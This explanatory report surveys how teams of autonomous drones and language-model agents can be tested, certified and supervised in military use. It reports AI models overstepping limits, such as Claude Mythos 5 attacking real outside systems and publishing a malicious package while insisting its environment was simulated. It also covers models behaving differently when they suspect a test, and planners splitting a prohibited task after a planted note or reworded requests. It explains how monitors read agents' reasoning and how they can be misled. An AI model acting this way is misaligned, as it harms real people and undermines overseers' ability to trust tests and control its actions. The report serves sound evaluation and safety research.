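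Richard and colleagues describe four ways a team can fail even though each part passed its own tests. In *emergence*, the team does something nobody can trace to one member, as when all four drones left the flooded village. In *joint inconsistency*, valid outputs contradict one another, as the supply, strike and collection plans did. In *propagation*, an error gains authority as it passes from agent to agent. *Configuration* means that how engineers connect the agents affects the result as much as which agents they choose, so a test of the language model alone covers only part of the system.

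A team of models can be less safe than its individual members, and attackers can exploit this. In an experiment the paper cites, two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. This shows that safety scores for individual models may not apply to a team of them. The 43% figure does not predict how often an ordinary team would fail, because the attacker chose the combination deliberately.

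Assembled teams can be tested directly, but four design choices with three options each give 81 possible teams. *Combinatorial testing* reduces the work because nine well-chosen teams are enough to include every pair of options. It catches faults caused by two options together but can miss a fault that requires three. Nobody has established that testing pairs is enough for teams of agents.

Ordinary variation can also hide the effect testers are looking for. If two versions of a team both succeed in about 80% of missions and testers run 50 trials of each, their scores will differ by eight percentage points or more in about a third of comparisons, purely by chance. Fifty trials of each version therefore cannot establish that a new arrangement is five points better. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

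The paper supports a strict rule from earlier research, which is to reopen the assurance case whenever the team's members or structure change, because "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". This rule would be hard to follow in war, since a team may lose and replace members every day. A more practical certificate would cover a range of teams, such as any four to eight drones of the same type, provided the evidence covered the whole range.

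### Ten narrower claims

There is little public evidence for broad claims such as "the system is reliable." Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, depending on how well the methods mature.

| Group | Claim | Method that could provide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent is fit for one stated role in stated conditions | Sampling scenarios from the declared range |
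| Specifiability | Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks right | Reviewing each recorded step |
| Specifiability | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | A checker between the model and its tools |
| Stability | Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs from the same starting point |
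| Stability | Testers can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Replaying runs, or changing one memory at a time |
| Stability | Corrections reach everything that relied on the old information, in time | Links from each record to whatever used it |
| Composability | Testers have measured and bounded how the team departs from tests of its parts | The same scenarios with different team structures |
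| Composability | Testers can observe and test what agents send one another | Deliberately distorted messages |
| Composability | Testers can trace a failure to its origin and follow how errors spread | Planting known errors |
| Composability | Testers can detect new abilities or goals that emerge in the team | Monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour |

Many of the methods are recent proposals that nobody has validated in military command. The researchers also left claims about supervision by operators off the list, because testing them requires experiments with people, and because nobody can judge whether an operator trusts a system too much without first measuring how the system performs.

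### Checking every state

Engineers can prove some claims instead of testing them on a sample of trials. A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it outputs the steps that lead there. For the four drones, it would find the sequence in which all of them look before any leaves, which ordinary trials might miss for weeks.

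Checking every state a team can be in is difficult because there are so many. If each drone can be in one of ten states, such as charging, searching or returning, a team of 20 has 10^20 combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

*Abstraction* shrinks the model by leaving out differences that do not affect the rule. If the drones are interchangeable and the rule concerns only how many are searching, the checker need only record how many drones are in each state. This leaves about ten million combinations, which the same computer could check in a fraction of a second.

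Engineers can also merge states, for example by recording a battery as "enough" or "low" instead of as a percentage. The simpler model must still allow everything the full system can do, so that any rule that holds in the simpler model also holds in the full system. However, the checker may report violations that could never happen, such as a drone that flies for ever because its battery stays at "enough". Engineers then have to restore some detail and try again.

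Even after abstraction, the result covers only a team of exactly 20, whereas a *parameterised proof* covers teams of every size. Suppose a team shares one landing pad and has one digital token, which a drone must hold to use the pad. A drone can pass the token on only after leaving the pad, and then no longer holds it. No step creates a second token, so two drones can never be on the pad together, however large the team is.

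Proving that a rule holds for teams of every size usually requires ingenuity. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no program can decide, for every design and every rule, whether the rule holds at all team sizes. For some restricted designs, though, checking a team of a few machines settles the question for any number.

A proof applies to the model, which may differ from the real team. If the radio message carrying the token gets lost, no drone can land. Engineers might let a drone create a new token after a long silence, but the team will have two tokens if the old one then arrives. The original proof would still be correct for the model, but it would no longer apply to the actual drones.

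A large language model has far too many states to enumerate, so engineers can instead assume that it might propose anything, and prove that a simple filter between the model and the robots blocks every forbidden action. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers verify a policy of permitted actions before deployment, and software then checks each proposed action against it. This suits a rule such as "never leave the search area", but a goal such as "keep the villagers safe" is too vague for a proof.

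### How many runs are enough

*Statistical testing* counts a team's failures without examining how the team works internally. If the true failure rate is *p* per mission and the missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions in a row without failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% after 29,956 missions. About 30,000 failure-free missions therefore support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If one mission fails, testers need about 47,000 missions in total to support the same claim.

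At an hour each, 30,000 runs would take a team more than three years of continuous flying, so testers would have to do most of them in simulation. If 20 drones fly 1,500 missions together, they log 30,000 individual flights but only 1,500 runs of the team, which supports a team failure rate below about 1 in 500.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and shared software makes them less so. Suppose a fault appears only on certain terrain, and testers run 300 landscapes 100 times each. The same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so in the worst case the 30,000 runs give only 300 chances to find the fault, and testers can conclude only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Richard and colleagues add that an agent's early choices affect everything it does later in a run. When errors depend on one another, the usual formulas can understate the uncertainty.

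If agents keep what they learn between runs, the system tested in run 20,000 differs from the one tested in run 1. Testers can wipe the agents' memory before each run, but the results then describe agents on their first day of service, not agents that have been learning for a month.

A failure rate measured in testing applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests, which an enemy has no reason to preserve. A rate of 1 in 10,000 might come from one jamming pattern that always defeats the team but came up only once in 10,000 tests. An enemy who discovers the pattern can use it every day.

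Repeated runs are still the best way to measure how much a system's behaviour varies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave to Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

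### Watching the running team

*Runtime verification* continuously checks a running system against a formally stated rule. Its results apply only to the mission in progress, but they come from the actual team under actual conditions, so testers do not need to predict in advance everything that could happen.

Kekatos and colleagues tested this approach in July 2026 in their simulated reconnaissance mission, in which three drones and a ground vehicle each collected one part of a prohibited intelligence file. The machines' planners were language models, and an adversary had planted a note with instructions to divide up the collection. In a separate study of seven planners, weaker models followed such instructions. The strongest models refused direct requests but complied when the request was reworded or split into harmless-looking parts, so a better model would not have removed the need for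 a monitor.

The main rule defines a violation over a sliding period of time, *W*. At time *t*, the team breaks the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- between *t* − *W* and *t*, its members together collected coordinates, images, communications data and access routes for the protected site;
- nobody with authority approved the collection during that period.

The attack broke this rule, the cap on the team's total radio emissions, and a rule against entering a sensitive zone without prior permission.

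The monitors form three levels. A monitor on each machine checks that machine's limits, a squad monitor combines the reports of the squad's members, and a mission monitor combines everything. The squad's computer numbers and timestamps every report, and stores it before sending it on. If the mission monitor receives reports 6 and 8, it can detect that 7 is missing. A clock outside the team ticks every second, so the monitor can also detect that a machine has stopped reporting.

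Each verdict records whether the team broke the rule and how complete the evidence is. A violation stands even if some reports are missing, because the ones that arrived are enough to prove it. A finding of "no violation" becomes "unknown" if relevant evidence is missing. The researchers compared this system with separate monitors on each machine and with a central monitor that ignored gaps in the evidence.

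| Monitoring | All reports arrive | One report lost | One machine jammed | Violations wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine separately | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 9 |
| Central, ignores gaps | 3 of 3 found | 2 of 3 found | 1 of 3 found | 3 |
| Three levels, detects gaps | 3 of 3 found | 2 found, 1 unknown | 1 found, 2 unknown | 0 |

When messages were lost, the central monitor and the three-level system missed the same number of violations. In those cases the central monitor gave an all-clear, while the three-level system reported that it could not tell. In 500 randomised missions, the three-level system found every violation when all reports arrived. When one relevant report went missing, it never wrongly cleared a mission, while the central monitor did so every time. The three-level system also raised no false alarms in seven legitimate missions that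 resembled the attacks, such as one in which a commander had approved the collection.

A monitor that always reports "unknown" would never give a false all-clear, so the number of unknowns matters too. That number depends partly on how long the monitor waits before it treats silence as a fault. With a two-second limit, it wrongly flagged a machine as silent about 2.9 times per mission. A five-second limit reduced this to 0.5 and a ten-second limit eliminated it, but with the ten-second limit the monitor took about nine seconds to detect real jamming. Under constant jamming, a commander might see "unknown" for most of a mission and would need a rule for what to do then.

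The mission monitor was fast enough, evaluating 1,000 simulated machines in 1.2 milliseconds. But it reports the prohibited file only when the team collects the last part, which is too late to prevent the collection. A warning after three parts would give people time to intervene, but it would also set off alarms for harmless missions that stop at three.

Kekatos and colleagues describe their trials as controlled experiments, not as a measurement of accuracy in the field. The perfect scores partly follow from the design. The main tests assume that the machines' reports are correct. In an extra test, machines under a cap of 900 bytes transmitted 1,200 but reported only 800, and the system detected the excess only because a separate radio sensor measured the true total. A patient opponent could also escape detection by spreading the collection over several missions.

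### Agents that suspect a test

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves much the same way in service. Language models pose an unusual difficulty because they can reason about whether they are being tested.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a fictional scenario without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real.

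Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. It acted much the same when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

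The company's tests before release had not predicted any of this. None had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and testers cannot test a kind of situation that nobody has thought of. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. This does not show that the failure rate is tiny, because most of the recorded runs probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system.

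In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in the separate AISI exercise. Those models could have been better trained or more aware of being tested. Either would produce the same test scores, but only better training would make the models safer in the field.

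Some models now very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. This suspicion may not have changed the model's behaviour, but it is hard for testers to find out because they have so few runs without it for comparison.

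Two forum posts offer early evidence about how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's audit linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not publish how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task telling the related model Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, as they come from a few days' work on a single task.

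Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the model may behave differently when it does not suspect one.

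Monitoring agents in service can compensate for weak tests, but it is also becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. Many monitors are themselves language models that read an agent's written reasoning. One type that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. A monitor that compares recorded actions with a formal rule cannot be misled by such reasoning, but it catches only what the rule covers.

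These findings apply only partly to military agents. A drone that follows hand-written steering rules cannot suspect that it is being tested, and its performance differs between test and field because of wind, glare and bad radio links. The findings are more relevant to planners and cyber agents built on language models, especially as armies mix real and simulated elements in their exercises. An agent that has spent months in exercises could mistake a real operation for another exercise.

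Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. This offers little reassurance to an army that wants agents to carry out cyberattacks. However, the models in these incidents ran without the safeguards Anthropic normally adds, and each worked alone. The incidents therefore show how a single agent can misjudge its surroundings, but provide no evidence about how a team would behave. The measured rates are also for particular Claude models, and may be quite different for a model trained differently.

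### What an evaluator could certify

Despite these limits, an evaluator could certify something useful about a team, as long as the certificate is narrow. For example, the evaluator might certify that four to eight drones of one type, running one version of the software, can photograph up to ten square kilometres of open ground in daylight. The certificate would apply only under stated conditions, such as wind below 10 metres a second and no more than 30% of messages lost.

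Makers of automated cars already define the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Richard and colleagues want to adapt the idea, but warn that roads and weather are much easier to list than an enemy's actions. A stated limit helps only if someone can detect when the team has crossed it. The drones in the example would need to measure their message losses, and return home or ask for instructions when losses exceeded 30%.

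The certificate should report the average and the variation, such as the range of coverage in nine missions out of ten. It should also report simulated and real results separately. Suppose the team completed 3,000 simulated missions and 60 real ones without failure. If the runs were independent, the evaluator could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in the simulator, but only below 1 in 20 in real flight.

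The certificate needs an expiry date because the agents' memory and a changing enemy can make the evidence obsolete even if nobody changes the software. Events such as the arrival of a new type of drone, a new language model or a measured change in behaviour should end it sooner. Freezing the agents' memory would keep the evidence valid for longer, but an agent that cannot remember yesterday's observations may be of little use. Evaluators could instead keep a frozen copy of the certified system, feed it a sample of the inputs from real missions, and measure how far the working system's behaviour differs from the copy's. The copy must stay fixed because a baseline that updates itself can hide a slow decline.

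Medical device regulators can agree with manufacturers on a range of changes in advance, and an army could do the same for routine updates. Someone must still take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and have the power to withdraw the team. An evaluator can report a failure rate below 1 in 20, but the authority that fields the drones must decide whether that is good enough for mapping a flood or guiding a convoy. In wartime, that authority will be tempted to extend an expired certificate because retesting keeps drones away from the front.

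## How a few people command many machines

A certificate for four to eight drones should also specify who supervises them, because drones that are safe with an attentive operator can be unsafe with one who is also watching thirty other drones.

### How many machines one person can supervise

*Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah developed a simple way to estimate it from two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person must spend on it before leaving it again:

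fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can work alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can attend to four others in the meantime, and so can handle five in all. If wind, obstacles or jamming cut the neglect time to 15 seconds, one person can handle only two. Ten machines would then need five operators instead of two.

Engineers can raise fan-out with better autonomy or better controls. Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds raises it from five machines to nine, and so does halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds.

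The formula assumes that each machine needs help just as the person finishes with the one before, but real machines need help at irregular times. If both times vary randomly around the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds, standard queueing theory predicts that each of five machines will wait about 19 seconds on average, while the person is idle a fifth of the time. The average wait is 7 seconds with three machines and 49 seconds with eight. A drone can hover harmlessly during the wait, but a ground robot might keep driving down the wrong road.

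Switching between machines also takes time, because the operator has to work out where the next one is and what it was doing. If that takes five seconds, each visit lasts 20 seconds and fan-out drops from five to four. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell found in 2008 that including such delays cut the predicted number of simulated aircraft per operator by up to 67%. The main cause was that operators lost track of the situation and didn't notice when aircraft needed help. Even when the system was highly automated and operators only had to handle exceptions, this reduced their capacity by 36%.

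Problems also tend to occur at the same time. If a jammer affects all five machines at once, the person reaches the last of them after a minute. If each machine can go only 40 seconds without help, the person reaches two of the five too late. This might happen even when the person's average workload over the day looks comfortable.

Finally, the formula assumes that the machines are independent. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* warns that agents depend on each other in more complex ways as their number grows, and that one error can lead to more errors across the team. For example, a ground robot stuck on a narrow track can block three others behind it, so that one problem sets off four alarms.

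Coordination can also reduce the operator's workload. When a drone fails and the others take over its strip of a map, the operator may not need to do anything. If each order also goes to a whole group, the formula counts groups instead of machines, so a person who can handle five groups of twenty is supervising 100 drones. This may reconcile RUSI's figure of 100 machines per operator with the 2007 prediction that nobody could control more than five. But it holds only while each group solves its own problems. If jamming breaks up the groups and each of the 100 drones needs attention, the operator can again handle five at best.

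### Steering, plays, limits and intent

Suppose one person commands twelve drones that are searching a valley for missing hikers. The person can command them in several ways, which differ in what they allow the person to know and correct.

| Way of commanding | What the person specifies | What the person can know | What the person can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering members | One drone's path | What that drone's camera shows | That drone, immediately |
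| Choosing plays | A rehearsed manoeuvre and a place | Which play is running and how it went in rehearsal | The choice of play, but not its steps |
| Setting areas and limits | Boundaries, times and maximum numbers | Where the group should not go | The boundaries, but not the choices made inside them |
| Stating intent | A purpose, with priorities and conditions | How the software restated the order | Misunderstandings that the restatement reveals |

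*Steering* gives the person the most detailed knowledge of one drone and almost none of the other eleven. The Australian article mentions a compromise, which is to steer a few leaders and let the rest follow. This takes less attention, but the person sees only what the leaders' cameras show, which may not include a follower caught in a tree.

A *play* is a manoeuvre that the team has prepared in advance, as in American football. For example, an operator looking for hikers chooses "search along the river", and the software assigns the drones to the two banks. Because the number of plays is limited, testers can examine each one, and the operator can learn what it looks like when it goes well. Plays suit common situations, but if the hikers are on an island that the play does not cover, the operator has to steer some of the drones or find another play that roughly fits.

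*Limits* instead rule out certain actions and leave the rest open. The person might tell the drones to stay inside the valley, keep above 50 metres and return by five o'clock. Software on each drone can enforce such rules without a radio link. But a group can obey every limit and still search badly, for instance by photographing the same meadow all afternoon. Limits therefore do more to protect people outside the search area than to help the people the drones are looking for.

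Stating *intent* in ordinary language requires the least work from the person and leaves the most to the software. "Find the hikers, keep out of the gorge and be back by five" contains a purpose, a condition and a deadline. If the drones cannot search the whole valley by five, the software must either leave part of it unsearched or bring them back late. The person can correct that choice only if the software reports it in time.

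*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) shows how such an order can go wrong even with three small ground robots. The user types keywords, and language-model software offers four commands, each with a score for how well it matches the keywords. The user picks one or writes another, then chooses a robot to carry it out. When the command was "run right", one part of the system passed it on correctly, but the part that identifies the user's intention switched to patrol mode, and a third part suggested "Patrol area". The scoring formula gives a command at least 0.6 out of 1 even if it shares no words with what the user typed, so a poor match can look like a moderately good one.

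*SwarmChat* claims high user satisfaction, but it reports no controlled user study and does not measure workload or error rates. Its users also address one robot at a time, which is closer to steering by voice than to commanding a swarm.

These methods work best in combination. An operator could state the purpose in words, check which plays the software has chosen, set limits that the drones enforce themselves, and take over a single drone when its camera shows something odd. The more machines there are, the more the operator has to rely on the plays and limits, because there is no time to steer each machine.

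### What the field exercises measured

The best evidence about plays at a large scale comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which held its final exercise at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021. It aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city. Commanders selected tactics, such as surveying a building, instead of steering the machines, and software assigned the vehicles.

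Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues used wearable sensors to estimate the workload of commanders who each supervised more than 100 real and simulated vehicles. Their study, *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, found that the commanders were overloaded only about 3% of the time.

This is strong evidence that one person can direct 100 machines through plays without constant strain. However, it comes from very few commanders, and other people in the field still looked after batteries, repairs and flight safety. Five minutes of overload would do little harm if spread over a quiet afternoon, but could be decisive if they came when several vehicles needed help at once. Low workload also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a commander may feel relaxed after failing to notice a problem.

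The human-swarm study by Chen and colleagues suggests that operators have a heavier burden when they help to plan as well as supervise. Their operator acted only three or four times for each simulated robot, but with 40 robots that meant acting about every five seconds, which left hardly any time to consider whether the plan was right. The trial with real machines had three operators for eight robots. The researchers may have wanted extra people for safety or to test the tablets, so the trial does not show whether one person could have managed all eight.

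Designers can reduce the burden by showing operators less information. CoRS, an Army project described by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, aims to let soldiers control several robots without being overwhelmed by their data. Its screens focus on communications coverage, terrain, enemy locations and critical alerts. However, Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that when software combines, scores and ranks information before operators see it, designers partly determine what operators can notice. If the software does not treat a slow loss of battery power across the group as a critical alert, the operator may not learn of it until the first drone has to land.

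### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge is the largest public attempt to make commanding by intent practical. DIU launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, another Pentagon organisation, and gave companies until 25 January to enter. Companies compete in short, increasingly difficult rounds of development called sprints. A company that fails one sprint cannot enter the next, and successful companies can move straight to further contracts.

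Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that people should command machines by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also promised that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". In the same statement he said he wanted to act "at increased speed and tempo".

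These aims conflict. If an orchestrator changes its plan every ten seconds and a person needs thirty to understand a change, the person will soon be several plans behind. The orchestrator could report only the important changes, but then it has to judge which ones are important. Explaining why a plan changed is harder still. An explanation such as "drone 7 moved north because drone 4 failed" may be true and easy to read, yet omit that the move left a village unobserved.

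The Department of War said in a progress statement on 19 November, reported by Newsroom America, that it was looking for technology that lets operators "seamlessly task, manage and understand" their vehicles. Max Strasiser, a leader of Project Agincourt, said the work would cut operators' workload and give commanders more options. The Department said it would publish the results when the challenge is complete. The statement did not include how many vehicles an operator had controlled or how often an orchestrator had misinterpreted an order, so there is no public evidence yet that Donovan's promise has been kept.

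An operator's understanding of what the machines are doing would not be hard to test. Researchers who study pilots sometimes pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the pilot what is happening. Evaluators could ask an orchestrator's operator where each group is, what it will do next and why it last changed course, then compare the answers with the records. They could also deliberately make the orchestrator misread an order and time how long the operator takes to notice. If most operators can answer the questions with ten vehicles but not with fifty, the Pentagon would know roughly how many vehicles an operator can follow.

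### When approval becomes a formality

Many armed forces promise that a person will approve important decisions. Richard and colleagues argue that to supervise a system, that person also needs a good idea of what it is doing, what it will probably do next and where its abilities end. They must have the authority and time to intervene. Research on aircraft, remote driving and industrial control shows how easily these conditions fail.

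*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other information contradicts it. The habit is partly reasonable, because if the last 500 suggestions were sound, checking the next is probably a waste of time. But an officer who has stopped checking will also accept a wrong one. Better software makes this worse in one respect, because operators pay less attention to a system that rarely fails and are less prepared when it does.

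Operators also lose awareness when they only watch. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. An operator who has been watching twenty drones must first work out how one of them got into trouble, which someone flying it would already know.

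An operator may have very little time to correct a drone. A drone flying at 15 metres a second towards a boundary 300 metres away will cross it in 20 seconds. If the operator takes eight seconds to notice the alert, ten to understand it and three to send a correction, the drone will already have crossed. An earlier warning would help, but it would also produce more false alarms about drones that were going to turn anyway. Richard and colleagues report that in remote supervision, the time available often predicts whether a person can take over successfully better than that person's experience does. Training therefore cannot make up for too little time.

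In one of their scenarios, software continuously reassigns tasks as military units change status, so the number of decisions each officer must review depends on how fast the software works. An officer who needs a minute to check a change properly can comfortably review 30 an hour. At 240 an hour, the officer has only 15 seconds for each, and the busiest hours are likely to be the most dangerous. The officer can then either approve everything, which leaves the decisions to the software, or delay changes that the units urgently need.

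A high approval rate alone does not show whether an officer is paying attention. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all suggestions, and someone who never looks approves 100%. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. An army could also insert known mistakes into the queue during exercises and count how many each officer catches. An officer who catches 18 out of 20 is providing a useful check, but if they catch only two, their review mostly adds delay.

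Better explanations may help operators, but not reliably. A fluent explanation can make a wrong suggestion sound plausible. Richard and colleagues review some experiments in which explanations improved operators' awareness, and others in which they added to mental workload or led people to trust the system more than it deserved.

If the machines must wait for a person's approval (a person "in the loop"), a broken radio link only delays the task. But if they act unless a person stops them (a person "on the loop"), a broken link has the same effect as approval, so an enemy could remove the human check just by jamming the radio. Waiting is the safer rule for serious, irreversible actions, even though it gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

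Another proposal is *adaptive autonomy*, in which software takes over more tasks when sensors suggest that the operator is overloaded. Longo's project in the Netherlands is studying this for soldiers and emergency services. Adaptive autonomy could prevent an operator from freezing when ten alarms sound at once, but it also leaves the operator with the least say in the most difficult situations. In a literature review, Longo warns that operators can remain formally responsible after they have lost the practical ability to interrupt or disagree. Organisations then tend to blame the operator closest to the machine.

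The most promising remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. An officer who has to review 240 small changes an hour will review none of them well. If onboard limits let the drones make harmless changes without approval, the officer could spend five minutes on each of the few that might endanger someone. Deciding in advance which changes are harmless is difficult, as the two "unit reassigned" orders in the section on testing showed, but people can at least do it without time pressure.

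### Commanding machines like subordinates

Officers sometimes reply that none of this is new. A general does not watch every soldier, and a captain out of radio contact has to decide alone. Many Western armies delegate through *mission command*, in which the commander explains what to achieve and why, sets limits and accepts some risk, and subordinates decide how to do it. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army.

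Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) develop this reply in detail in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that if "meaningful human control" requires a person to watch continuously and be able to intervene at any moment, it wastes the advantages of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the purpose and limits and the machine acts within them. How much control the law requires an army to keep is a separate question.

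Their argument relies on a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach the area, and the commander assigns a driverless ground vehicle to carry the soldier out. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to report if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3%, so it continues and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle requests approval, but the message is delayed. It takes the detour anyway, the commander approves it when the request arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons alive.

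The story is a good argument against rigid control. If the vehicle had waited by the tree for permission, the soldier might have died. A sensible human driver would also have taken the detour. The story also includes some good practices. The vehicle repeats its orders before leaving, its limits are numbers it can measure, and the army has tested and certified it for this kind of mission.

But the vehicle gained more freedom because its radio failed. If designers make that a general rule, an enemy who jams the link can loosen the limits on a machine, and in most military tasks a commander would want the opposite. The approval also came too late to control anything, because the vehicle was already on the detour and turning back might have lost more time than it saved. A better original order would have covered a lost link: "If you cannot reach me, you may add up to 15%, but do not cross open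 ground." The commander would still be delegating, but would have chosen the extra freedom beforehand instead of discovering it afterwards.

Hepworth and colleagues also use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to machines. Bunker thought that machines could handle risk acceptance but not mutual trust, and he gave mixed verdicts on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four mixed verdicts to "yes", with qualifications for shared understanding and initiative. This is too generous, because they decided how the vehicle in the story would behave. The story can illustrate what they mean, but it cannot show that a real vehicle would understand the order.

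They agree that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, but think that a commander's confidence in a tested machine may be enough. It may well be for a narrow job, but trust between people does more than predict reliability. After six months together, a captain can often guess how a lieutenant will handle something neither of them has seen before. A lieutenant who copes with a blocked road will probably cope with a flooded one, while a machine that has passed a hundred tests with fallen trees may fail at the first burnt-out car. A software update can also change the machine's behaviour overnight without changing its appearance.

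The comparison weakens further as the number of machines grows. Armies normally give a commander only a handful of immediate subordinates, even under mission command, because delegating well takes time. Those subordinates may each misunderstand an order differently, and one is likely to ask what it means, whereas fifty copies of the same software will probably all misunderstand it in the same way. Richard and colleagues describe a related problem that arises when software changes the priorities of several units. The commander sees the same new list whether the software has responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the original intent, and so cannot tell which happened.

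Mission command is therefore a good model for writing orders to machines that state a purpose, measurable limits and what to do if contact is lost. But it only weakly supports giving machines the same discretion as people. An army can justify that discretion only with evidence about the particular system in the particular job, which should include how the system behaves when its orders do not fit the situation.

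### Why a stop order may not stop everything

People who accept wide delegation to machines often rely on being able to call them back, but this is hard to guarantee. Serhii Kupriienko of Swarmer thinks that intervening in a swarm is impossible. Even if he is wrong, a radio order cannot reach a drone whose radio is jammed.

If each of twelve drones has a 90% chance of receiving a stop order, the chance that all twelve receive it is 28%. Sending the order three times raises this to nearly 99%, but only if the losses are independent. As with the two generals, asking for confirmation does not remove the doubt, because a silent drone may have missed the order or stopped and failed to report it.

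If only some drones in a swarm receive an order to stop, the others may assume they have failed and take over their tasks. To prevent this, each drone that stops should tell its neighbours that it was ordered to, and they should stop too and pass the message on. An enemy could halt the whole group by forging one such message, so the drones must check its digital signature before obeying it.

A more dependable method is to give each drone permission to continue that expires unless the commander renews it, rather than have the drone wait for an order to stop. If permission lasts 30 seconds, a drone that loses contact will stop by itself within 30 seconds. Suppose the commander's radio renews permission every five seconds and half of all messages fail independently. The chance that six renewals in a row fail is 1 in 64, so with twelve drones in the air, needless stops would be common. If permission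 lasts 60 seconds, the chance of losing all twelve renewals falls to about 1 in 4,000, but a drone flying at 15 metres a second could then travel 900 metres after the commander wanted it to stop, up from 450 metres.

Expiring permission also lets an enemy halt the team by jamming it. That risk is usually acceptable for a mapping flight, but the rule would be terrible for the vehicle carrying the wounded soldier, which would stop in the woods as soon as it lost the link. The designers have to decide for each task whether unwanted stopping or unwanted continuing is worse, and the commander has to know which they chose.

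Even an order to stop must be defined for each type of machine. A ground robot can brake, but a small helicopter that switches off its motors will fall. A winged drone cannot stop in midair, but it can circle until its battery runs low, land where it is or fly home. Recalling the drones does not bring back anything they have already dropped, and if all twelve fly home at once, they need separate heights and landing times or they may collide.

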